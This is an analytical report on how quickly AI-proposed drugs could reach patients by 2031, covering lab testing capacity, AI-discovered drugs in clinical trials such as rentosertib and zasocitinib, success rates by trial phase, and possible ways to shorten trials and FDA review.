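Governments have begun to pay for more testing capacity. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation had put $100 million toward a national network of automated laboratories by July 2026. Britain already had the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory, where researchers can use robotic equipment. Private investors had put $200 million into Lila alone by the time the company spoke to Brodsky.

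The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It is meant to connect the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies, and it relies heavily on existing facilities. Opening those facilities to more users could increase testing sooner than building new ones, though many scientists already struggle to get enough time at them.

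Google DeepMind recommends that public research bodies rent out bench space to people who want to test AI's predictions. The company has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for experiments. The advice is sound if good ideas are going untested for lack of laboratory space. A new laboratory that wins funding in 2027 might open in 2029, which would leave only two or three years to test ideas before the end of 2031. That's enough for many rounds of cell experiments but not for long studies of how a material ages.

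### Failed and untested proposals

The published successes come from a much larger set of proposals. By February 2025, people had entered at least 203 research goals into Co-Scientist, and the *Nature* paper reports laboratory tests for three biomedical problems. Most of the other goals were probably never meant to reach a laboratory, so they shouldn't be counted as failures. Gottweis and colleagues measured the quality of the hypotheses for all 203 goals with a tournament in which AI compared the ideas with one another. In the Stanford experiments, even human experts' ratings of untested ideas were a poor guide to the results.

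Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin propose treatments for ten more diseases to show how widely it could apply, but their experiments covered only macular degeneration. In the first leukemia round, oncologists chose five of the 30 shortlisted suggestions for testing, and three succeeded. Those successes depended partly on the oncologists' choices, so the results don't show how the AI's list would have done without them.

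Few of these studies properly compare the AI's proposals with alternatives chosen without it. To find out how much Co-Scientist adds, a laboratory could test its leukemia picks alongside drugs drawn at random from the same list of 2,300 and others chosen by oncologists working without AI. Many cancer drugs kill leukemia cells in a dish, so even a random selection might have some successes. Peltz's liver experiment is unusual because it included human choices for comparison, though only two.

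Unreported failures also make the AI systems worse. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers for information about earlier work, and Gottweis and colleagues list its lack of access to negative results as a limitation. Without those results, an AI system may recommend a drug to one laboratory after it has already failed in five others. If teams published the AI's full ranked list of proposals before starting their experiments, and then reported every result, other scientists could avoid repeating failed tests and calculate a real success rate.

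## AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

A drug that works in cells and animals may still fail in people. As of November 18, 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker. Counts of how many are in development differ between sources, because the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug.

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, is one of the more careful counts. Presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, it covers 117 "AI-enabled" drugs, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. The count includes AI-originated and AI-assisted drugs. Sixty of them had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The companies took a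 median of 6.5 years from their founding to start their first Phase 1 trial, so even reaching human trials has been slow.

Three of the most advanced drugs show how long the later stages take.

| | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib | GB-0895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Lung scarring | Psoriasis | Severe asthma |
| AI's part | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Helped people find the molecule | Optimized an antibody |
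| Starting point | Target identified in late 2019 | Compound identified in 2020 | Roughly 2021 or 2022 |
| Phase 3 patients | About 320 | 1,801 in the two main trials | About 1,570 in two trials |
| Main Phase 3 results | Late 2029 | December 2025 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Regulator's decision | September 2030, if the company's plan holds | Mid-March 2027 | Probably 2030, if the trials succeed |

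### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two standard drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how software from Insilico Medicine chose the drug's target. The software combined data on gene activity in patients' lungs with maps of how genes interact and with text from papers, trial records and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a family of proteins that drugs can often block, and to targets new to the disease. TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked it to several processes that cause scarring but had not identified it as a target for treating this disease.

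Insilico tested its method by training it on older data and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up later. The test shows that the software can anticipate the industry's interest, but not that it can find targets that work.

A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the best ones. The first molecules bound tightly to the protein, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved in water. The team redesigned them and had a drug candidate about 18 months after starting the search for a target. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review from October 2026, gives three to five years as the usual time for this work.

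Phase 1 tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people, and a separate Phase 1 trial in China gave similar results. The first patients joined a Phase 2a trial in June 2023, and the last one finished in August 2024. Another 25 months passed before Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in Phase 3, on September 9, 2026.

The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks at 47 Chinese hospitals. Its main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). It will also record how long patients go before their disease first gets worse.

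According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, report initial results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it in September 2030. The trial registry gives a slightly earlier date for the main results, October 2029. The recruitment plan looks cautious, because enrollment would finish about seven months sooner if each hospital recruited as quickly as those in Phase 2a did.

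If the plan holds, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years from target to approval. AI may have saved 1.5 to 3.5 years at the start, so the same path might have taken about 12 to 14 years without it. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a company reach a drug candidate quickly, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### What a 12-week trial of 71 people can show

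The Phase 2a trial had 71 patients. Three groups of 18 took different doses of rentosertib, and the other 17 patients took a placebo. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 milliliters at the top dose and fallen by 20.3 milliliters on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0* notes that the gain exceeds roughly 80 milliliters, which doctors consider the smallest change that matters to patients.

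The groups were too small to measure the benefit precisely. At the top dose, the 95% confidence interval (the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well) ran from a gain of 10.9 milliliters to a gain of 185.9. On placebo, it ran from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference between the groups of about 119 milliliters, with a range from just below zero to around 240. The drug may therefore work very well, though the data don't quite rule out that it has no effect.

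Lung capacity is also hard to measure consistently. *AI Meets IPF*, an account of the trial by Insilico's own researchers, mentions two patients whose pre-treatment readings differed by more than 600 milliliters from one visit to the next. One error of that size could shift a group's average by more than 30 milliliters. Because these two patients' starting values were uncertain, the researchers repeated the analysis without them.

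The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Seven of the 18 people on the top dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). These counts include events that the drug may not have caused, and a gap of four could easily be due to chance. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The trial could have missed a rarer side effect, because a drug that harms one person in 50 has a 70% chance of harming none of 18 patients.

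Blood tests offer some support for the claimed benefit. A marker of collagen production fell most at the top dose, and patients whose marker fell further tended to gain more lung capacity. This would be expected if the drug reduced scarring, but the researchers measured many proteins, so the pattern could have arisen by chance. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes another drug, bexotegrast, that slowed the loss of lung capacity and eased coughing in a 12-week Phase 2 trial. Its maker, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial in early 2025 on the advice of independent safety monitors. Toby Maher, a lung specialist at the University of Southern California, notes that several drugs for this disease have failed in late-stage trials over the past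 decade.

The Phase 2a result therefore justified a larger trial, but it was a weak basis for predicting that trial's outcome. All the patients were in China, as they will be in Phase 3. A second Phase 2a trial, in the United States, is due to enroll 60 people, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Chinese regulators may well approve the drug before the FDA does, since the FDA could ask for more evidence from patients outside China.

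### Zasocitinib

The evidence for the psoriasis pill zasocitinib is much stronger. AJMC (2025) reported the first Phase 3 results in December 2025. The two main trials had 693 and 1,108 patients and compared the drug with a placebo and apremilast, an older pill. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 30 to 32% on apremilast and 11 to 13% on the placebo. More than 90% of the patients who responded kept their improvement through week 60.

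Serious adverse events were also more common with zasocitinib, affecting about 3% of patients in the first 16 weeks, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and less than 1% on placebo. Takeda said the results raised no notable new safety concerns.

A third trial directly compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, skin was completely clear in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it suppresses an inflammatory signal. Stein Gold was the trial's principal investigator, so this explanation is not independent.

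If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, wide use could still take years. Bristol Myers Squibb expected deucravacitinib to be a blockbuster when it launched in 2022, but three years later its worldwide sales were only $291 million, according to pharmaphorum. Zasocitinib may sell better because it is more effective, and some analysts predict annual sales of up to $5 billion if regulators also approve it for other diseases.

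### GB-0895

GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate Biomedicines. It blocks TSLP, a protein that helps trigger inflammation in the airways. Doctors already prescribe another TSLP antibody, tezepelumab, which patients take every four weeks. Generate says it used AI to make GB-0895 bind more tightly and last longer, so that a patient would need only two injections a year.

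A Phase 1 trial in 96 patients supported the claim that the antibody lasts longer in the body. Its half-life was about 89 days, meaning that half of it was still in the body almost three months after a dose. That is good evidence that the drug could be given infrequently, but not that infrequent injections will prevent asthma attacks as well as existing treatments do.

Generate started the first of two Phase 3 trials in December 2025, which its chief executive says was within four years of beginning the program. Each trial is due to enroll 786 people. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the company expects to finish enrollment in the first half of 2028, and that the registry lists main results as expected in late 2028 to early 2029. OpenAI puts the FDA's average review time at 9.9 months. If preparing the application takes three months, as Insilico assumes, and the review takes the average time, approval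 could come in the first half of 2030.

### Drugs that failed

The first AI-designed drugs to enter human trials did badly. CAS, a chemical information service, lists the first three as DSP-1181, EXS21546 and DSP-0038, all from the British company Exscientia's AI system. Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo finished the exploratory research for DSP-1181 in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. The drug, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered Phase 1 in January 2020. Two years later Sumitomo disclosed that it had dropped the drug because it hadn't met the study's criteria, according to an Endpoints News report that IntuitionLabs cites.

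| Drug | Developer | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Missed the criteria of its Phase 1 study |
| EXS21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Too little room between a helpful dose and a harmful one |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Leukemia | Two deaths related to treatment in Phase 1 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe in 91 adults, but missed its goals for itch and inflammation |
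| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Missed its main goal for efficacy in an early trial |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe, but with little evidence of benefit |

EXS21546 and SGR-2921 failed because of their effects on the body at the doses needed. The last three drugs seem to have been safe in patients but not effective enough against the disease. In the ALS trial, a blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI had identified the drug in that trial. Verge has since moved from developing its own drugs toward partnerships.

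REC-994, once Recursion's lead drug, shows the risk of reading too much into mid-stage results. In Phase 2, the malformations it was meant to treat shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on the placebo. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) nevertheless described the trial as giving little evidence that the drug worked, and Recursion's share price fell by more than a tenth. In May 2025 the company dropped REC-994 and two other drugs in trials.

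Companies also drop drugs for reasons unrelated to their test results. Bristol Myers Squibb ended work on another Exscientia molecule in October 2025 while cutting $1.5 billion in costs. Absci, which designs antibodies with AI, stopped funding its first antibody and looked for a partner to take it over, even though early data showed that it lasted longer in the body than older rival drugs. An idea can therefore pass its tests and still go unused because nobody will pay for the next test.

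### Success rates by phase

The most widely cited success rates come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis of drugs from biotech companies that had built their research around AI. By December 2023, 24 of these drugs had completed Phase 1, 21 of them successfully, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. Ten had completed Phase 2, four of them successfully.

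A newer analysis by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, compared small companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. Over the latest three years, the AI group's success rate in Phase 1 was 75%. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) calls this a substantial advantage. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI drugs had finished Phase 3 for a comparison.

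| Group of drugs | Success in Phase 1 | Success in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group's AI drugs | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| IQVIA's AI drugs at small companies | 75% | About the same as similar companies |
| Boston Consulting Group's historical averages | 40–65% | 30–40% |
| The FDA's figures for all drugs | About 70% | About 33% |

The Phase 1 advantage of AI-discovered drugs depends heavily on the comparison. Success rates of 75% and 88% are well above the historical average of around 50%, but IQVIA's 75% is barely above the FDA's general figure of 70%. IQVIA's comparison is the fairest because it matches companies by type and size, but its group of AI drugs was also small.

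The Phase 2 results are even less certain. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 17 to 69%. The sample is too small to rule out that AI drugs are only half as likely as others to pass Phase 2, or twice as likely. They have shown no advantage so far, and IQVIA's result makes a large one less probable, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they have none.

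Studies also differ in which drugs they count. Boston Consulting Group found ten completed Phase 2 trials by the end of 2023, yet more than two years later Haque and colleagues found only eight drugs that had completed the phase, probably because the definitions differed. What counts as a success also varies, since companies sometimes stop developing a drug after Phase 1 for business reasons.

Better results in Phase 1 would still be valuable. OpenAI reports that only 7.9% of drugs entering Phase 1 eventually win approval. If the share passing Phase 1 rose from 50% to 88% and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about 14% would win approval. Those later rates might fall, however, because drugs that used to fail early could fail later instead. Roland argues that IQVIA's figures count against this worry, because the AI group did no worse than its peers in Phase 2.

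### Why a good molecule isn't enough

A drug depends on two separate ideas. The first is that blocking or activating a certain protein, called the target, will help patients. The second is the design of a molecule that blocks or activates that protein. AI can be excellent at designing the molecule and still be wrong about the target.

Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it, how long it lasts and whether it causes harm at useful doses. Chemists have measured these properties for many thousands of compounds, so AI has plenty of data to learn from, and a laboratory can check a new design within weeks. Rentosertib's designers fixed its problems with solubility and liver enzymes long before any patient took the drug.

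Phase 2 is usually the first real test in patients of whether a drug acts on the right target. Few such results exist, because each new target takes years of work to produce one clear answer. Cells and mice often respond differently from people, and a gene's unusually high activity in diseased tissue may be a result of the disease rather than its cause. Ren and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong target often leads to a Phase 2 failure years later.

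Most AI companies have avoided this risk by choosing targets that biologists already knew. The largest share of drugs in IQVIA's group had a molecule designed with AI, typically against a known target. Fewer had a target found with AI, and only a handful had both, as with Insilico's rentosertib. The average success rates are therefore mainly evidence of how well AI designs molecules.

The data firm PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, suggests that the higher Phase 1 success rates may instead reflect better choices of target. This is possible because some targets are dangerous to block. But better targets should help most in Phase 2, where AI-discovered drugs have not yet shown an advantage.

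The division between the phases isn't absolute. Once a target is proven, a better molecule can still make a large difference to patients. Zasocitinib and deucravacitinib block the same protein, but zasocitinib cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients in Phase 3. A proven target also makes GB-0895, which blocks TSLP, more likely to succeed than rentosertib, which blocks TNIK. Trials of tezepelumab have already shown that blocking TSLP helps people with severe asthma, whereas no large trial has yet shown that blocking TNIK helps people with scarred lungs.

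If AI became much better at choosing targets, success rates in Phase 2 should rise. Rentosertib comes closest to testing this, but one drug can't settle the question. A failure could mean that TNIK was the wrong target, that the dose was too low or that the molecule was too toxic. A success would be more informative, but it wouldn't show how many of the software's other choices would have worked.

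### Which of these drugs could meet a five-year deadline

If the question includes ideas AI has already discovered, zasocitinib is the drug most likely to be in use by the end of 2031, provided it is accepted as an AI drug. GB-0895 could be in use more than a year before that deadline if its trials succeed. Rentosertib has a smaller margin, and Insilico's plan allows only six months for the regulator's review. A ten-month review would move approval to January 2031, and adding a one-year delay in recruitment would push it past the deadline.

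The trials may also fail. According to the FDA, only 25 to 30% of drugs move on from Phase 3. If GB-0895 and rentosertib each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 51%. GB-0895's chance is probably better than 30% because its target is proven.

Most of the other 115 or so drugs in Haque and colleagues' count are at an earlier stage. A drug that finishes Phase 2 in 2027 could complete a two-year Phase 3 trial in 2030 and win approval in 2031, if the company wastes little time between trials. OpenAI puts the median clinical development time at 8.3 years, so at the usual pace a drug entering Phase 1 in late 2026 has almost no chance of approval by the end of 2031. The number of AI drugs in use by then therefore depends mostly on those already in Phase 2 or beyond.

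For the new-ideas reading, the table below starts each drug's clock again in December 2026 and assumes that it takes as long as before.

| Pace | Time taken | If AI had the idea in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, from target to end of Phase 2a | 4 years 8 months | August 2031 |
| GB-0895, from start of program to Phase 3 | About 4 years | About December 2030 |
| Zasocitinib, from compound to expected decision | 6 to 7 years | 2033 |
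| Rentosertib, from target to planned approval | 10 years 9 months | September 2037 |

At rentosertib's pace, a new drug would finish its first small trial in patients a few months before the deadline. Better design software would help only a little. Insilico's fastest projects have produced a drug candidate from scratch in nine months instead of 18, but saving nine months would still leave approval in late 2036.

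Money and computing power don't guarantee that AI-designed drugs will reach trials quickly. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected AI-designed drugs to be in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. At the end of July 2026, the company still hadn't named a drug candidate.

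Repurposed approved drugs, such as vorinostat for liver scarring, already have a safety record, so they have a better chance than new drugs of getting from idea to patients in five years. They dominated the AI-discovered drugs in trials before 2020 but made up only about 15% of them in 2023.

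## Whether clinical trials and approval can be made shorter

A new drug can reach patients by the end of 2031 only if its trials go much faster than usual, and trials have recently become slower. The median time from the first human dose to approval was 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 and 9.7 in 2023, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. That matches the peak in 2022, when the pandemic was still disrupting research.

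### Where ten years go

The table gives a rough breakdown, assuming a drug goes through three trials in turn and each takes the median time to recruit patients.

| Part | Latest figure | Share of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 16.3 months per trial | 41% |
| Gaps between trials | About 20 months in total | 17% |
| The FDA's review | 9.9 months | 8% |
| Everything else, including treatment and follow-up | About 41 months | 34% |

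Averages and medians from different sets of drugs don't add up exactly. Small Phase 1 trials probably recruit faster than the median, in which case the last row should be larger.

Part of the slowdown comes from a rise in the share of cancer trials, which tend to recruit slowly. They recruited faster in 2025 than in 2024, but their larger share raised the overall median recruitment time from 14.9 months to 16.3. Companies also took three months longer between trials to study their results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next trial, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). An IQVIA announcement on Business Wire put these gaps at 17 months in 2024, down from 32 in 2022.

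The FDA's review, by contrast, has become much shorter. It took 26.6 months in 1992 and now takes 9.9, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Even an instant decision would shorten the ten-year process by only about 8%.

### Amodei and Teslo on one-year trials

In an interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. A better drug is more likely to pass, but hospitals still have to find patients, and the patients have to take the drug long enough for its benefits and side effects to show.

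Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers test drugs for it in rats without ovaries, which lose bone similarly, and the results predict outcomes in patients unusually well. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase 3 trials, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. The FDA's general figure of 25 to 30% is much lower, probably because it counts success differently. Yet the osteoporosis trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait until enough people break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

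The example shows that a high success rate doesn't make trials short. But a drug can be almost certain to work and still work only modestly, whereas Amodei's argument depends on drugs with very large effects. A standard formula shows how much a larger effect helps:

people per group = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who break a bone on the comparison treatment, and p₂ is the share on the new drug. The factor 10.5 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Suppose 1% of the comparison group break a bone within one year and 3% within three years. A drug that prevents 30% of these fractures lowers the three-year figure to 2.1%, and the formula gives about 6,400 people per group.

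| Fractures the drug prevents | People needed, three-year follow-up | People needed, one-year follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12,900 | 39,300 |
| 50% | 4,100 | 12,500 |
| 90% | 920 | 2,800 |

The top left figure falls within the range of real osteoporosis trials. The bottom row supports Amodei's view, since a one-year trial of manageable size could show that a drug works if it prevented 90% of fractures. Researchers can also stop a trial early if interim results are overwhelming, as Teslo acknowledges.

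However, the formula assumes that the drug works fully from the first day, and bone may take many months to strengthen. Side effects are a bigger problem. About 1,400 people in the one-year trial would take the drug. If it seriously harmed one person in 1,000, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of them was harmed during the trial. A harm that takes two years to appear would not show up in a one-year trial of any size.

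A reader commenting on the essay at Asimov Press, its publisher, defends Amodei by imagining an AI far more capable than today's drug-design programs. It might invent accurate simulations or test its drugs on lab-grown organs. The reader argues that if every patient then became perfectly healthy within months, nobody would need 15 years of follow-up. That seems right for diseases whose symptoms a drug can visibly cure, but less convincing for prevention, where success means that a fracture or stroke doesn't happen. Teslo also doubts that AI could predict human results so reliably without much more data from people, which would have to come from early trials. Speeding up those small trials may therefore be the best way to make later ones more predictable.

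### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a quickly measured marker used in place of a slower outcome. For example, a trial could measure bone density instead of counting fractures. Researchers can measure bone density in every participant, while only a few in a hundred break a bone, so the trial could be smaller and shorter.

The FDA can already approve drugs based on surrogate endpoints, and often does so for cancer. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on such endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, which the study attributed to their shorter trials. It estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. If so, AI's drug ideas will probably reach patients first in diseases where results come quickly, regardless of how capable AI is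 in other areas.

Getting a regulator to accept a new surrogate marker can take longer than the trials it would replace. Qualifying bone density took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered trial data, a slow and unclear process, and weak incentives to pay for a tool that competitors can also use. AI could help analyze the data, but companies would have to share them first. A drug idea from 2027 will therefore depend mostly on markers that regulators already accept or are close to accepting. A drug may also improve a marker without helping patients, and the FDA still prefers to measure how patients feel, function or survive when feasible.

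### Starting the first human trial sooner

In Australia, a company can begin most early trials once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the national regulator. The regulator doesn't repeat the scientific review, but it can inspect or stop a trial. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, says that Australian trials can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol, the detailed plan for the trial.

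To start a trial in the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission as well as an ethics board's approval. The FDA's formal review takes only 30 days, but companies take an average of 380 days to go from requesting a preliminary meeting to submitting their application. Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can then take up to 13 more months. The 380 days aren't directly comparable with Australia's 70, because companies spend much of that time producing safety and manufacturing data, some of which they would need in any country. Teslo estimates more modestly, from informal interviews, that Australian sites start dosing patients about twice as fast.

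China is also faster. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) gives 220 days for China and 380 for the United States. An FDA official writes in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase 1 trials "may take up to two years" in the United States and nine months in China. This compares the slow end of the American range with what seems to be a typical Chinese trial, so it exaggerates the gap. For some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, Chinese researchers can start their own trials with fewer formalities, though HHS warns of weaker oversight and quality control.

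The FDA is trying to catch up with Australia and China, where companies can already take a drug for its first trial. In June 2026 it clarified how little manufacturing data a first trial requires, which it expects to save companies 6 to 12 months. In September it launched a pilot program in which universities, hospitals and other research institutions help companies prepare their applications (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The pilot is too new to have measured results.

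### Faster reviews and fewer trials

The FDA has shown that it can review a drug in weeks. In June 2025 it created a voucher for companies under which it aims to decide on one drug in one to two months, instead of six months or more. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists nine approvals between December 2025 and July 2026, all under the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. The FDA reports that it approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after filing. That is about eight months faster than the average review, but companies submit parts of these applications early, so some of the work happens before the count of days begins.

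The program may not last, so a company that starts designing a drug in 2027 can't count on a two-month review in 2031. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The health department says the pilot is continuing, but the agency has reportedly shelved it quietly (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). The FDA also has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary's temporary successor resigned effective December 4, and the agency now has another acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

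Another reform would have the FDA require, by default, one main trial plus supporting evidence instead of two main trials. In late 2026 this is still a draft, which the agency published in June and opened for comments until September 22. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that either the trial must be "highly persuasive" or the supporting evidence must be strong. The company may still need a larger, longer or additional trial to show that the drug is safe.

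The change will probably save less time than it seems to. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that a single study has already been the most common basis for approving a new drug since 2017, and worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness is getting weaker. Companies that do run two main trials often run them at the same time, so dropping one mainly saves money. It could still shorten recruitment, perhaps from 16 months to eight if the same hospitals had to find half as many patients.

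### Rare diseases and treatments for one person

Some diseases have too few patients for a large trial. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA advances a plausible mechanism framework for rare disease drug development*, 2026). The framework would rely more on evidence that a treatment corrects the known cause of a disease. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advises companies to plan early how to collect more safety data, because there may be little when such a treatment is approved. In October the FDA announced a broader plan for rare diseases, which one analyst said could leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

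A treatment can reach a single patient much faster because it doesn't need full approval. In early 2025, researchers developed a personalized gene-editing therapy for an infant in six months. OpenAI also describes a company, Valius, that uses ChatGPT to help analyze rare tumors. Four of Valius's clients were receiving experimental drugs through an FDA pathway for single patients. An AI-originated treatment could therefore reach one person well within five years, though one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the treatment would help others.

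### New uses for approved drugs

A medical idea from 2027 probably has the best chance of reaching many patients by the end of 2031 if it is a new use for an approved drug. Factories already make the drug, and its safety record often lets researchers skip Phase 1 and begin with a trial in patients. American doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for a disease that isn't on its label, so use can begin before the regulator has ruled on the new use.

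Suppose an AI system suggests an old drug for a new disease in January 2027. Laboratory tests take six months, and preparing a trial takes another six. A Phase 2 trial with a year of recruitment and six months of follow-up would then finish in mid-2029, when some doctors might start prescribing the drug. Formal approval would come in August 2032, after a two-year Phase 3 trial, three months to prepare the application and a ten-month review.

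A drug's existing safety record may not be enough to support its use in a different group of patients. People with cancer may accept side effects that people with early liver scarring would not, which matters for a cancer drug like vorinostat. The June draft also lets companies rely on an approved drug's known effectiveness, but this mostly helps with a new dose or form. Using the drug for a new disease will normally require new evidence that it works. If the patent has expired, it can be hard to find someone to pay for the trial, because competitors could sell cheap copies for the new use too.

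### AI in recruitment and paperwork

AI can search medical records for suitable patients, help choose hospitals and draft documents for regulators. OpenAI cites an analysis estimating that such tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. No such saving is visible across the industry yet. Roland finds evidence that AI affects success rates at small companies, but not that it affects overall speed.

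The gaps between trials may be easier to shorten, since no patient has to recover or fall ill during them. IQVIA's executive argues in Applied Clinical Trials that AI could help companies make decisions and prepare the next trial sooner. IQVIA sells trial services, so it has an interest in this view, but removing the gaps entirely would cut the ten years to eight years and four months.

AI might also prevent mistakes in trial plans. HHS cites a study which found that 45% of companies' changes to trial protocols were at least partly avoidable. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, argues in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) that faster regulation does little for a badly designed trial. Recruitment also depends on doctors having time to explain a trial and on patients being willing and able to take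 part, and better software can only partly help with these.

### The shortest credible path for an idea from 2027

The next table estimates how quickly a completely new drug could win approval if an AI system proposed it in January 2027 and every step succeeded. It covers one rare disease and one common one. The rare disease kills half of patients within a year, and the drug halves that rate. By the formula above, a trial would need only about 150 people to show this. The common disease is osteoporosis, with fractures as the outcome. Both estimates assume no gaps between trials.

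| Step | Rare fatal disease (months) | Common chronic disease (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 9 | 9 |
| Animal safety tests and manufacturing | 9 | 12 |
| Permission and preparation for the first trial | 3 | 3 |
| Early human trials | 9 | 24 |
| Recruitment for the main trial | 9 | 16 |
| Follow-up in the main trial | 12 | 36 |
| Preparing the application | 3 | 3 |
| Regulator's review | 6 | 10 |
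| Total | 60 | 113 |
| Approval | End of December 2031 | About June 2036 |

The drug for the rare disease would barely meet the deadline. A two-month review would bring its approval forward to about September 2031, and a surrogate endpoint that cut follow-up by six months would save a little more. But finding 150 patients in nine months could require hospitals in several countries, and a single gap or repeated experiment would delay approval until 2032.

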